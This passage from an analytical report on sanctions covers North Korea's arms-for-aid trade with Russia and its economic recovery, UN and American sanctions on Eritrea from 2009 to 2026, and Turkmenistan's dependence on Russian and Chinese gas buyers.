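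Estimates of the amount of ammunition differ. One government told the team that Russian ships carried as many as 9 million rounds in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a British research group that uses public information, first estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds for August 2023 to March 2025, though it focused on the most common calibres. In March 2026 it estimated 8 to 11 million rounds since mid-2023. These estimates leave little doubt about the scale of the trade, although the governments that supplied the earlier figures are all opponents of North Korea.

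North Korea began sending troops to Russia in October 2024. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a public research body, counted 21,000 in four deployments up to December 2025, according to Security Council Report. In April 2025, Russia and North Korea admitted the first deployments. In return, Russia has provided refined oil far above the UN cap, banking links, air defence equipment and data from missiles fired in combat, which has helped North Korea improve the missiles' guidance. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, has been breaking the Council's embargo, which was supposed to prevent all of these exchanges.

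North Korea also earns money from workers abroad. Before the 2017 bans it had close to 100,000 of them, mainly in China and Russia, and it kept much of their pay. The Council gave other countries until December 2019 to send them home. Many stayed, and the monitoring team has since accused Russia of employing North Koreans in breach of the Council's resolution.

North Korea's newest source of income is stolen cryptocurrency. The monitoring team's second report, from October 2025, estimated that the country stole about $1.2 billion worth in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the 2025 figure came from a single theft in February, from the exchange Bybit. The nine-month total equals nearly 60 percent of the country's recorded exports in 2016 and about 5 percent of its national income. The regime cannot spend all of it, because some is lost in converting it to ordinary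 money and exchanges freeze some. But the thefts require no buyer, harbour or mine, and Chinese customs officers cannot stop them.

### The end of the UN panel

The Council's panel of experts documented these violations in 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. It had begun to investigate the arms shipments to Russia when its mandate came up for renewal. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, while China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia and China had together vetoed new sanctions in May 2022, so the Council was already unable to add measures when it lost the panel that monitored the existing ones.

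The resolutions remain binding on every UN member. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work. The team can publish what its members know but has no UN mandate. It often attributes its evidence to a single unnamed participating government, which makes its findings easy for Russia and China to dismiss. According to Security Council Report, some Council members also seem to think the team lacks the authority of a UN body. In the spring of 2026 the Council had not agreed on a chair for its North Korea sanctions committee.

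### Growth since 2023

Output began to grow again in 2023. The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026) quotes a Bank of Korea official who said that output had passed its 2017 level. The table shows the bank's growth estimates. The last column compounds them into an index that starts at 100 in 2016, the last year before the export bans took full effect.

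| Year | Growth in output, percent | Output, 2016 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 2017 | −3.5 | 96.5 |
| 2018 | −4.1 | 92.5 |
| 2019 | 0.4 | 92.9 |
| 2020 | −4.5 | 88.7 |
| 2021 | −0.1 | 88.6 |
| 2022 | −0.2 | 88.5 |
| 2023 | 3.1 | 91.2 |
| 2024 | 3.7 | 94.6 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 97.9 |

On these figures, the economy was larger in 2025 than in 2017 but still about 2 percent smaller than in 2016. If output had grown by 1 percent a year from 2016, it would have been about 9 percent above that year's level by 2025. Sanctions and the closed border both held back growth, but the estimates cannot show how much each contributed after 2020.

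Manufacturing grew by 6.6 percent and construction by 6.3 percent in 2025, according to NewsTomato's *지난해 북한 경제 3.5% 성장…1인당 국민소득 187.3만원* (2026). NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth* reports that a Bank of Korea official, Seo Jeong-seok, said arms exports had stimulated related industries. The bank counts what soldiers and workers earn abroad in national income but not in domestic output, so the growth rates above leave out part of what the regime gains from Russia.

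These are outsiders' estimates, and the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* reports that some specialists think the Bank of Korea is too optimistic. The estimates are better for showing the direction of change than for measuring a difference of a percentage point or two, which is about the size of the remaining gap with 2016.

In a November analysis, the Institute for National Security Strategy called North Korea's economic growth temporary. It attributed much of the growth to military production for Russia's war and warned that living standards could suffer when wartime demand fades (summarised in Sokolin 2026, *North Korea's surprising economic success will be short-lived, report suggests*).

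This is plausible, since no other customer would want so many shells. But demand may fall slowly, because Russia will have to refill its stores after the war. In April 2026 its defence minister reportedly went to Pyongyang to negotiate military cooperation for 2027 to 2031. The two countries also opened their first direct road bridge in September 2026, and the Bank of Korea expects Russian tourists to support shops and services. Even if Russia stops buying, North Korea will keep the air defences and improved missiles it has gained.

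### Why China holds back

China could do North Korea far more harm than any other country could, but China's leaders have more to lose from a collapse than from a nuclear-armed neighbour. If North Korea collapsed, China would lose the buffer that well over 100,000 Chinese soldiers died for in the Korean War, and could face refugees crossing a land border of some 1,400 kilometres and doubt about who controlled the warheads.

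A threat works only if the target believes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China valued North Korean disarmament at 10 and a collapse at -50. Cutting off the oil would then make sense only if disarmament were more than five times as likely to follow as collapse. Kim can see this too, so he has reason to doubt that China would do it. The weaker his country becomes, the riskier it is for China to cut off its oil, so poverty gives him some protection from Chinese pressure.

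China's conduct fits this account. It voted for all ten sanctions resolutions and enforced the 2017 export bans well enough to cut North Korea's earnings by nine tenths, but it resisted a full oil embargo, which might have brought the country to a standstill. Supporting the sanctions also reduced American pressure on Beijing while Trump was threatening war with North Korea and tariffs on China.

Russia's return has weakened China's position further, because if China cut supplies now, Russia could replace some of them, though probably not all. North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in June 2024 and has had one with China since 1961. Both countries congratulated Kim when the ruling party held its congress in February 2026.

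### The intervention of 1956

Moscow and Beijing once joined forces to restrain Kim Il Sung, in 1956, when they had more power over North Korea than any outsider has had since. Soviet aid was helping to rebuild the country after the Korean War, and more than 400,000 Chinese troops were still stationed there.

Kim Il-sung had been removing rivals with ties to other communist countries. He had Pak Heon-yeong, the leading communist from the south, condemned to death as an American spy. In September 1956 Mao Zedong told the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan that Chinese leaders had advised Kim against executing Pak, and that Kim had seemed to agree but had Pak shot after returning home. Mikoyan reported the conversation to Moscow in *Cable from Cde. Mikoyan from Beijing concerning the 8th CCP Congress* (1956).

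Earlier that year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had denounced Stalin's crimes, which encouraged Kim's critics to attack Kim's own personality cult at a party meeting on 30 and 31 August. Kim's supporters shouted them down, and Kim removed them from their posts. Four of them fled to China, and the North Korean ambassador in Moscow asked both patrons to step in.

Radchenko's *We do not want to overthrow him* uses newly opened Soviet papers to reconstruct what followed. Mikoyan and Peng Dehuai, who had commanded the Chinese forces in Korea, arrived in Pyongyang on 19 September. They told Kim to reverse the expulsions and assured him they did not want to remove him. Kim apologised and promised Mikoyan he would never repeat his mistakes. On 23 September the party returned two leading critics to its central committee and restored the four exiles' membership.

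Kim went back to ruling as before almost as soon as the envoys left, and over the next two years he purged his critics for good. On the outcome scale, the envoys' visit achieved a brief change in practice at home.

Historians disagree about how close Kim came to losing office. Andrei Lankov thinks the envoys probably meant to replace him, whereas Balázs Szalontai thinks they only wanted to undo the expulsions. The Soviet papers support Szalontai's view. Mao told Mikoyan, "we do not want to overthrow him, but want to help him."

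*North Korea in 1956* (Person, 2019) goes further and argues that neither the critics nor the envoys seriously threatened Kim. A detail in Person's notes supports the view that the patrons' demands were modest. The handwritten Soviet record of the talks with Chinese leaders included a condition that reprisals against honest party members stop, but someone crossed it out. Person's earlier study, *New Evidence on North Korea*, also argued that Kim exaggerated the rivalry between pro-Soviet and pro-Chinese factions so he could purge critics of his policies. If so, his critics had weaker ties to foreign governments than he made it seem, and those governments had less reason to take risks for them.

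Despite their power, Moscow and Beijing settled for a promise because they cared most about keeping North Korea as an ally, and Kim never threatened to leave the communist camp. Both also had reasons not to depose him. Radchenko points out that Khrushchev had just renounced Stalin's methods, including the removal of disobedient clients, and that he deferred to Mao on Asia. Mao did not want Moscow deposing foreign leaders, since he too was open to criticism for personal rule.

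They also kept no one in Pyongyang to make sure that he kept his promise. In late 1957 Mao even apologised to him for the interference, when China and the Soviet Union were beginning to compete for his support. Chinese troops left the country in 1958.

### Whether patrons keep their clients in power

North Korea has had patrons throughout its existence, so we cannot tell from its history how long it would have lasted without them. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) compared every autocratic client regime of a great power between 1946 and 2010 with other autocracies. Soviet support reduced the risk of collapse, but support from the United States, France or Britain made no measurable difference to how long a regime survived.

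Casey attributes the difference to coups. Soviet advisers made their clients guard against them with measures such as political officers in army units and security services that spied on commanders. Western governments sent money and weapons but did much less to prevent coups. Casey said in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), that Western clients lasted about as long as autocrats with no foreign support, despite billions in aid.

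This helps to explain why the regime survived the loss of Soviet money in the 1990s. If Soviet support had mattered mainly as a way of organising the army and police, North Korea could keep most of the benefit, because it could run the existing organisation without Soviet help. Had the money mattered most, losing it should have put the regime in mortal danger.

The fate of other Soviet clients suggests that organisation was not always enough. Mohammad Najibullah's government in Afghanistan fell in April 1992, a few months after Moscow ended its aid, and Ethiopia's military ruler, Mengistu Haile Mariam, fled in May 1991. Both had been fighting strong rebel armies. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third after 1990, roughly as much as North Korea's, but neither government faced an armed rebellion and both survived. Four countries are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that losing a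 patron is most dangerous for a ruler who is already fighting an armed rebellion.

The study offers only limited evidence about North Korea's present patrons because it ends in 2010 and compares Soviet with Western support. Neither China nor today's Russia is known to supervise loyalty inside the North Korean army, as Soviet advisers did in client states. Their support is closer to what Western governments used to give their clients, which did not make those clients last longer. Such support might still matter more in a country that already has effective protections against coups and mainly lacks money and fuel.

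### What North Korea has conceded

Outsiders have twice obtained a pause in the weapons programme. In October 1994, with its Soviet oil gone and the United States considering an attack on Yongbyon, North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production there. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and, with its allies, two nuclear power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

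This counts as changed conduct abroad, the first result on the outcome scale, and it is the most substantial concession outsiders have won from the regime. The loss of Soviet supplies had made fuel oil valuable enough to bargain with. The threat of force also contributed, so the concession was not the result of economic pressure alone.

Kim Jong Un gave up less in April 2018, when he announced a halt to nuclear tests and long-range missile launches. He had declared his nuclear force complete five months earlier. The halt made his meetings with Trump possible. He resumed intercontinental missile launches in 2022, with the sanctions still in place and the Security Council too divided to respond.

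Neither pause led to disarmament, and no loss of trade or money has removed a North Korean ruler or ended the regime. The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 did reduce the resources the regime uses to rule for several years, but by 2025 Russian orders and stolen cryptocurrency had replaced much of what it had lost.

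## Sanctions over conduct abroad: Eritrea from 2009 to 2026

The UN and the United States asked much less of Eritrea than of North Korea. They wanted it to stop interfering in neighbouring countries, which Isaias Afwerki could have done without giving up any power at home. He also had no nuclear weapons and no patron like China. If sanctions can change how an isolated dictator behaves abroad, Eritrea should have been one of the easier places to do it. The UN kept sanctions on Eritrea from 2009 to 2018, and the United States did so from 2021 to 2026.

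### What the Security Council demanded

The first charge against Eritrea concerned Somalia, where a weak transitional government was fighting Islamist insurgents. The strongest of them was Al-Shabaab, an ally of al-Qaeda. Ethiopia supported the government. Eritrea, which had fought a border war with Ethiopia and still treated it as its main enemy, supported the insurgents. UN investigators reported in December 2008 that Eritrea had given Somali armed groups political, financial and logistical help, but Eritrea denied this.

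The second charge concerned Djibouti. In June 2008 Eritrean and Djiboutian troops fought over Ras Doumeira, a headland on their border, and a nearby island. Djibouti pulled its troops back afterwards, but Eritrea kept its own in place even after the Security Council told it to withdraw.

At the African Union's request, the Council adopted Resolution 1907 on 23 December 2009. Thirteen members voted for it, Libya voted against and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Eritrea over Its Role in Somalia* (2009). The Council told Eritrea to leave the disputed area, account for missing Djiboutian soldiers and stop arming groups that tried to destabilise the region. It made no demands about elections, political prisoners or conscription.

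The Council banned arms sales to and from Eritrea, including spare parts, training and technical help. It also created a travel ban and an asset freeze for Eritrean leaders and companies, but these applied only to those that a Council committee listed. Nearly eight years later the list had no names on it, as the UN's *Report of the Monitoring Group on Somalia and Eritrea* (2017) noted, so in practice the UN sanctions were an arms embargo.

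The Security Council came closest to restricting Eritrea's income in December 2011, after its monitors had accused Eritrean intelligence officers of plotting to bomb an African Union summit. It asked governments to make sure that money from Eritrean mines did not pay for violations of its resolutions, but it did not ban buying Eritrean gold.

### What the UN monitors found

The monitors investigated each year whether Eritrea was complying. Their findings differ a good deal from one demand to the next.

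| What the Council wanted | What Eritrea did while under UN sanctions |
|---|---|
| An end to support for Al-Shabaab | Monitors found no evidence of direct support in 2011–12, and nothing conclusive in any report from 2014 to 2018 |
| Withdrawal from the disputed border with Djibouti | Withdrew in 2010, under an agreement that Qatar brokered |
| Information about missing Djiboutian soldiers | Denied holding any, until two escaped in 2011; freed four in 2016; Djibouti was still asking for 13 in 2018 |
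| An end to support for other armed groups | Still backed Ethiopian and Djiboutian rebels in 2017 |

Eritrea had not let the monitors into the country since 2011, so they could have missed evidence. In 2017 one neighbouring government told them that Eritrea was still helping Al-Shabaab. Another neighbour and some regional administrations in Somalia partly supported this claim, but the monitors could not substantiate it. Eritrea's neighbours had strong reason to produce proof, and their failure to do so for several years suggests that any remaining help was small.

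The evidence that Eritrea supported Ethiopian rebels is stronger. In late 2016 a group called Patriotic Ginbot Sebat sent 111 fighters from Eritrea into northern Ethiopia, where security forces killed or captured most of them. The monitors found that one of the captured weapons was a sniper rifle Romania had exported to Eritrea's defence ministry in 2004. A defector who had handled the group's finances said Eritrea paid the group about $12,500 a month. Many of the other witnesses were prisoners or defectors whom the monitors met under Ethiopian supervision, so the rifle is better evidence than their testimony.

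### Why the help to Al-Shabaab stopped

The UN's *Report of the Monitoring Group on Somalia and Eritrea* (2012) gave three reasons for the change. Eritrea had fallen out with Al-Shabaab's leaders. Since August 2011, Al-Shabaab had been losing ground to African Union, Kenyan and Ethiopian troops. International scrutiny had also made it riskier for Eritrea to help Al-Shabaab directly.

The monitors' coordinator, Matthew Bryden, gave the sanctions more credit in public. He told Reuters, in a report NewsDay carried, that his team was arguing that sanctions had caused any improvement in Eritrea's behaviour. Eritrea was then lobbying to end the embargo, and Bryden wanted to keep it because of the other violations. His remark is therefore weaker evidence than his team's written findings, in which scrutiny was only one cause of the improvement.

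The sanctions may have helped persuade Isaias to drop al-Shabaab, but they also covered support for Ethiopian rebels, which Eritrea continued. He probably valued the rebels more. Al-Shabaab was a difficult partner that was losing its war, while the rebels gave him a way to hit back at Ethiopia, which still held land that an international commission had awarded to Eritrea.

The sanctions are more likely to have contributed to Eritrea's withdrawal from the Djibouti border. Eritrea ignored the Security Council's demand to withdraw throughout 2009, then accepted an agreement mediated by Qatar on 6 June 2010, less than six months after the sanctions began. The mediation also let Isaias withdraw without handing the disputed area to Djibouti, because Qatari observers took it over. The sanctions and the mediation probably both mattered, but a single case cannot show how much each contributed.

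This result also depended on Qatar's observers staying. In June 2017 Djibouti sided with Saudi Arabia in a quarrel among the Gulf states and downgraded its relations with Qatar. Qatar withdrew its observers within a week. Djibouti's foreign minister said Eritrean troops then entered the disputed area before pulling back.

### What the embargo hurt and what it left alone

The arms embargo put direct pressure on Eritrea's air force. In 2012 the monitors estimated that only a quarter to a third of the country's military aircraft were fully operational, and they blamed the shortage of parts and technical help. Eritrea is so poor that some of the fleet would probably have been out of service anyway, but this is still the best evidence that UN sanctions reduced the regime's means of rule.

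Eritrea evaded the embargo. It had two helicopters overhauled in Italy and one in Russia, with its transport ministry as the official customer. They came back painted white, and satellite images later showed them parked beside the air force base in Asmara, the capital. Investigators traced 45 boxes of North Korean military radio equipment addressed to a company in Asmara, a shipment that broke the UN embargoes on both countries. The monitors also reported in 2012 that senior commanders were making at least $3.6 million a year by smuggling weapons out through Sudan.

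Eritrea's first large modern mine, Bisha, began producing gold in 2011, a little over a year after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. A Canadian company, Nevsun, owned 60 percent of the mine, and Eritrea's state mining corporation owned the rest. UN monitors estimated that the government received 7.1 tonnes of gold that year, potentially worth more than $400 million.

Later figures are lower, and they are more reliable because a Canadian law obliged Nevsun to publish what it paid to foreign governments. For 2016 it reported about $43 million in taxes, royalties and related fees, $38 million for exploration rights and $16 million in dividends to the state corporation. The sanctions did not affect any of this income, which totaled about $97 million, or nearly 4 percent of the $2.5 billion that Civica gives as the size of the economy. Eritrea does not publish a budget, so the monitors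 could not tell how the government spent the money.

In 2015 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates went to war against the Houthis, an armed movement that had taken over much of Yemen. Eritrea, just across the Red Sea, let both countries use its land, waters and airspace. The UN's *Report of the Monitoring Group on Somalia and Eritrea* (2016) described a permanent military base under construction at the airport of Assab, in southern Eritrea, with a new seaport beside it. A year later, satellite images showed Emirati tanks and fighter jets there. The Emirates also paid to train about 20 Eritrean cadets at their own military colleges and other institutions.

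Neither government published the terms, so outsiders do not know how much Eritrea earned. The monitors concluded that the base violated the arms embargo, but the Council did not act. The embargo became harder to enforce once two rich states with powerful allies on the Council wanted something that only Eritrea and its neighbours could offer.

### Peace with Ethiopia and the end of the UN sanctions

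Abiy Ahmed became Ethiopia's prime minister in April 2018 and soon accepted the commission's border ruling. News24 (2018) credits this decision with setting off reconciliations across the region. Eritrea and Ethiopia signed a declaration of peace on 9 July. Somalia joined them in a cooperation agreement in September, and later that month Isaias met Djibouti's president in Saudi Arabia. Several armed groups in the region announced that they would stop fighting. More than eight years of sanctions had not ended Eritrea's support for Ethiopian rebels, but Isaias had little reason to continue it once Ethiopia made peace.

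The Security Council unanimously lifted all its sanctions on Eritrea on 14 November 2018 (United Nations, *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2444 (2018), Security Council Lifts Sanctions on Eritrea*, 2018). Members cited the lack of conclusive evidence that Eritrea supported Al-Shabaab, and the new peace agreements. The Council also expressed satisfaction that mining money was not paying for violations, although its monitors had complained a year earlier of a "chronic lack of transparency" in the mines.

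Eritrea had not met every demand and had still not accounted for the missing Djiboutians. The Independent (Uganda) reported that the last two weeks of negotiation were about Djibouti's concerns. But African governments had originally asked for the sanctions, and now Ethiopia and Somalia were asking the Council to end them. Despite its concerns, Djibouti welcomed the decision to lift them.

Ethiopia's ambassador predicted that the new climate would also benefit human rights, but Human Rights Watch saw no sign of it. In a statement on ReliefWeb, *UN Security Council Lifts Arms Embargo on Eritrea*, it pointed out that Isaias still refused to hold elections and that conscripts were still serving indefinitely. Isaias had long used the sanctions as an excuse, citing them as proof that Eritrea was under threat, but he changed nothing at home when they ended.

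### The American sanctions over Tigray

The peace between Eritrea and Ethiopia turned into a military alliance. In November 2020 Abiy's government went to war with the regional government of Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, and Eritrean troops fought on Abiy's side. Witnesses and human rights groups accused the Eritrean troops of massacres, mass rape and looting.

The United States responded in 2021. In August it sanctioned General Filipos Woldeyohannes, the chief of staff of Eritrea's armed forces, under its Global Magnitsky programme, which targets human rights abusers. On 17 September President Joe Biden declared the situation in northern Ethiopia a national emergency. According to OFAC (2022), the Treasury office that administers American sanctions, he used a law that lets a president block foreigners' property during such an emergency. In November the Treasury put six Eritrean names on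 its list, which Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* sets out:

- the Eritrean Defence Force
- the ruling party, the People's Front for Democracy and Justice
- Abraha Kassa, the head of intelligence
- Hagos Ghebrehiwet, the party's chief economic adviser
- the Hidri Trust, a holding company linked to the party
- the Red Sea Trading Corporation, which the UN monitors had described as the government's main buyer of foreign goods

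On paper these sanctions were tougher than the UN's, because they covered the whole army and the whole ruling party, and the Treasury actually listed people. But the United States acted without the Security Council, traded very little with Eritrea, and left the state mining corporation off its list. Chinese companies owned most of the mining industry by then, so American pressure would have been harder to apply than in Nevsun's time.

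The sanctions did not get Eritrea out of Tigray. Ethiopia had announced in March 2021 that Eritrean troops would withdraw, but they stayed, and in the autumn of 2022 they joined a new offensive. The war ended that November with an agreement between Ethiopia and Tigray's leaders, which Eritrea did not sign. Eritrean troops left several large towns, including Shire and Axum, around the end of the year, but Human Rights Watch reported in May 2026 that they were still occupying parts of Tigray and committing abuses there.

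Eritrea's partial withdrawal came more than a year after the sanctions but within about two months of the peace agreement, so the end of the fighting explains it better than the sanctions do. Ethiopia no longer needed Eritrean help, and Tigray's forces had agreed to disarm.

### How Washington let the sanctions lapse

A national emergency of this kind ends after a year unless the president renews it. Donald Trump renewed this one in September 2025, in a notice that referred to continuing threats to peace in Ethiopia and the region (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Ethiopia*, 2025). A year later he let it expire, and on 18 September 2026 the Treasury removed the Eritrean names from its sanctions list.

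Eritrea's coast had become much more valuable in the meantime. War with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf oil normally reaches the ocean, and more of that oil now had to travel by the Red Sea. According to Steptoe, the route through the Red Sea and the Suez Canal normally carries 12 to 15 percent of world trade and about 30 percent of container traffic. Its southern entrance, the Bab el-Mandeb strait, lies near Assab. The Houthis had already shown how easily they could disrupt traffic there, when oil shipments through the strait fell by more than half between the first eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. In September 2026 the Houthis were advancing again in Yemen, as Getachew reported.

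Egypt brokered the talks between Washington and Asmara, according to Semafor's *US plans to reopen ties with Eritrea* (2026). Egypt is an ally of Eritrea and distrusts Ethiopia, whose prime minister has said that his landlocked country needs access to the sea. According to an American government document about the plan to lift the sanctions, Washington had told Ethiopia not to take a port by force. Isaias could therefore hope for an end to the sanctions and some protection against Ethiopia, his strongest neighbour.

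The State Department told AFP that both sides had carried out the Tigray peace deal unevenly and that it was time to adapt American policy to "current realities", according to the agency's report in The New Indian Express. The department did not argue that Eritrea had earned a softer policy. Washington was softening its policy on Ethiopia too. A few months earlier, it had ended a blanket refusal to license arms exports there, also without a public explanation, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

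Some restrictions on Eritrea were not part of the emergency and remained after it ended. Steptoe listed three in May 2026: the separate sanctions on General Filipos, a policy of refusing arms exports to Eritrea's armed forces and police, and a suspension of nearly all visas for Eritreans.

In *Washington's Eritrea Reset*, Johar (2026) objects to calling this a lifting of sanctions, arguing that they expired automatically and Eritrea won nothing. Johar is right about the legal procedure, but Trump had renewed the emergency a year earlier and could have done so again, so letting it expire was a decision. Johar also calls Eritrea "sanction-free", overlooking the measures on Steptoe's list.

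### Whether the sanctions failed

Bandow (2026), a fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *American Sanctions Didn't Improve Eritrea's Brutal Government* that the sanctions neither changed Eritrea's conduct abroad nor moderated Isaias's rule, and that engagement might work better.

According to Johar's article, both the UN and the American sanctions responded to regional crises, not to how Isaias governed Eritrea. It therefore makes little sense to fault them for failing to achieve reform at home, which nobody had made a condition of lifting them. Bandow's point about conduct abroad is stronger, since Eritrean troops were still in Tigray when he wrote.

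The history of the UN sanctions also gives little support to Bandow's hope for engagement. In 2018 Eritrea got relief from sanctions, peace with Ethiopia and a warm welcome from its neighbours. Isaias freed no one of note and kept conscription, and two years later his army was fighting in Tigray. This engagement did not improve his government's behaviour, though a longer or better-planned one might achieve more.

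Human Rights Watch opposed lifting the American sanctions before Eritrea took major steps. It argued in May 2026 that lifting them without accountability for the crimes in Tigray and clear human rights benchmarks would signal tolerance of future abuses. Its conditions would have tied relief to how Eritrea was governed at home, which neither the UN nor the United States had done.

Isaias probably would not have agreed to much. The sanctions had not been painful enough to get his troops out of Tigray, and freeing prisoners or ending conscription would have been riskier for him than withdrawing them. But he clearly wanted relief, and Washington might have obtained something small in return, such as news of the officials who disappeared in 2001. The State Department's stated reasons for ending the sanctions did not include any Eritrean concession. Isaias has now twice seen sanctions end because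 other governments' interests changed, which gives him good reason to wait out any third round.

Eritrea's information minister, Yemane Gebremeskel, told Reuters that the sanctions did incalculable damage and "were not warranted by any metrics", according to Garowe Online's *US removes sanctions on Eritrean Defense Forces* (2026). They probably did some harm, because the ruling party and the army control much of the economy, and a foreign bank that feared American penalties might have refused even payments for ordinary imports.

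Eritrea has no published budget or reliable national accounts, so nobody outside the government can check how large the damage was. Yemane also had an obvious reason to blame foreigners for Eritrea's poverty. If the harm was as great as he said, Isaias put up with it for almost five years rather than withdraw completely from Tigray.

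## Buyers who could stop paying: Turkmenistan's gas and cotton

Turkmenistan's customers could cut off its gas income, but no coalition of states has tried this. Russia, the main customer before China, cut its purchases by almost three quarters in 2009 and stopped buying in 2016. These two episodes are the best available evidence of how much income a Turkmen ruler can lose, although Russia was not punishing the government for how it ruled.

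### A closed country with one main customer

Turkmenistan can earn foreign money from pipeline gas without letting in many foreigners. A Turkmen state company, Turkmengaz, produces the gas, a foreign state company buys it, and presidents or ministers settle the terms. In *Turkmenistan: Power, Politics and Petro-Authoritarianism*, Annette Bohr (2016) of Chatham House, a London institute, noted that no government agency published what the country earned from oil and gas. The government also kept foreign companies from owning a share of its giant onshore gas fields, where most could work only as paid contractors. The one exception was China's state oil company, CNPC, which in 2007 received a licence to explore for and produce gas.

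The government was just as wary of visitors. Turkmenistan had about 8,000 foreign tourists in 2007, compared with about 1.7 million in Kyrgyzstan. Bohr argued that the government stayed out of international bodies to escape foreign scrutiny and influence rather than to become self-reliant.

A pipeline also ties the seller to the buyer at the other end. Turkmenistan has no ocean port from which to ship gas elsewhere, and its neighbours have gas of their own to sell, as Stronski (2017) pointed out in *Turkmenistan at Twenty-Five*. Plans for pipelines under the Caspian Sea to Europe and through Afghanistan to India date from the 1990s. Neither pipeline is operating, although Turkmenistan is now building a line as far as the Afghan city of Herat.

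### How much gas China buys

Turkmenistan expects to produce about 76 billion cubic metres of gas in 2026, the same as in 2025, according to Reuters' *Turkmenistan Targets 76 Bcm Gas Output in 2026* (2026). China is the main foreign buyer, and Uzbekistan also buys some.

China and Turkmenistan disagree about how much gas China buys. In March 2026 Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov, the former Turkmen president, told Chinese television that his country had recently been sending China about 40 billion cubic metres a year. *China and Turkmenistan cannot get their gas export numbers straight* (Brant and Kearin, 2026) reports that three days later China's ambassador put the 2025 figure at roughly 30 billion and said he expected about the same in 2026. China would be buying about 39 percent of Turkmen output by the ambassador's figure and about 53 percent by Berdimuhamedov's.

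The ambassador's figure is more believable, because he gave it for a particular year and Reuters also describes the pipelines as carrying a little over 30 billion cubic metres annually. The difference matters to the budget, since 10 billion cubic metres would bring in almost $2 billion a year at the $185 per thousand cubic metres that China reportedly paid in the mid-2010s.

Berdimuhamedov also said that the two countries were working to raise exports to 65 billion cubic metres. That would require a fourth pipeline, Line D. Work on it began in 2014 but stopped several years ago, reportedly because of a dispute over price. The ambassador said the project was still under discussion. China can wait, since the three existing lines have spare capacity.

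In April 2026 the two countries started a new phase of work at Galkynysh, the giant field in eastern Turkmenistan that supplies much of this gas. *PRC–Turkmenistan Gas Ties Hedge Hormuz Risk* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a CNPC subsidiary won the $4.6 billion contract, but does not name a lender. Turkmenistan would normally have to pay for the construction, and it may again have borrowed the money from China, which would then be the lender as well as the builder and the customer. China's state development bank lent it $4 billion in 2009 and $4.1 billion in 2011 for earlier work on the field. Turkmenistan repaid its Chinese loans in gas, so it earned less cash from each delivery.

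### What happened when Russia stopped buying

In 2008 Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, wanted to keep Turkmen gas away from rival buyers, so it promised to pay European prices, minus transport costs, from 2009. Then the financial crisis cut European demand, and Gazprom faced buying gas that it could not resell at a profit. It tried to buy less in March 2009, but Turkmenistan refused.

In April an explosion tore open a main pipeline to Russia and halted 92 percent of Turkmenistan's deliveries there. The Turkmen government said Gazprom had caused the blast by suddenly taking less gas, while Gazprom blamed old pipes. Engineers reportedly repaired the damage quickly, but by Bohr's account Gazprom took no more gas until the start of 2010. It also paid no compensation, although its contract required it to pay for agreed amounts even if it didn't take them. Turkmen officials put the loss at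 $1 billion a month.

Bohr's export figures, in billions of cubic metres, show how long the recovery took:

| Year | To Russia | To China | To Iran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 39.1 | 0 | 6.5 | 45.6 |
| 2009 | 10.7 | 0 | 5.8 | 16.5 |
| 2010 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 19.8 |
| 2011 | 10.1 | 14.3 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| 2012 | 9.9 | 21.3 | 9.0 | 40.2 |
| 2013 | 9.9 | 24.4 | 6.0 | 40.3 |
| 2014 | 10.0 | 25.9 | 9.0 | 44.9 |

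Exports fell by almost two thirds in a year and only returned to about their previous level in 2014. Income can only be estimated. Gazprom paid an average of about $140 per thousand cubic metres in 2008, so its purchases that year were worth roughly $5.5 billion. For 2010, a presentation published by the OSCE, a European security organisation, assumed prices of $195 for Russia and $180 for China. At those prices, and with the volumes in the table, sales to the two countries come to about $2.5 billion, less than half of what Russia alone had paid in 2008.

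Berdimuhamedov stayed in power, but his survival does not clearly show what happens when a ruler loses his main customer, because Turkmenistan's rulers and elite could expect the money to return. The pipeline to China opened in December 2009, eight months after the explosion, and China lent the $4 billion for the gas field that year.

Turkmenistan had no replacement buyer in January 2016, when Gazprom stopped buying its gas altogether after a dispute over price and unpaid bills. Russia was by then a much smaller customer and had taken less than a quarter of Turkmen exports in 2014, but energy prices had also slumped, and Turkmenistan was using part of the gas it sent to China to repay loans. In January 2017 Turkmenistan also cut off gas to Iran over unpaid debts, which left China as almost the only buyer.

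The 2016 halt made an existing crisis worse. The government had already devalued the manat by about a fifth in January 2015. Over the next two years, according to Stronski, it paid some wages late, cut subsidies and restricted purchases of foreign currency. Shops ran short of food, and rationing followed. Unofficial estimates put unemployment at around 50 percent. A few protests broke out, which was rare in such a repressive country. Stronski concluded that the Turkmen system was far more fragile than its first 25 years suggested.

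Nearly ten years later the same family is in power. The government made the population bear much of the loss, and in 2019 it ended the free household gas, electricity and water that Turkmens had received since the 1990s. Meanwhile it kept spending on prestige projects, including a $2.3 billion airport that opened in September 2016 and an Asian indoor sports festival a year later that cost an estimated $5 billion. Some of those contracts were probably too far along to cancel, but a ruler who could still spend that much was probably not yet near his breaking point.

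The currency controls may even have helped him reward his supporters. In November 2026 a dollar cost 3.5 manat at the official rate and 19 to 20 manat on the street, so anyone the state allows to buy dollars at the official rate can resell them for more than five times as much. Shortages of foreign money hurt most citizens, but they make access to the official rate a valuable favour.

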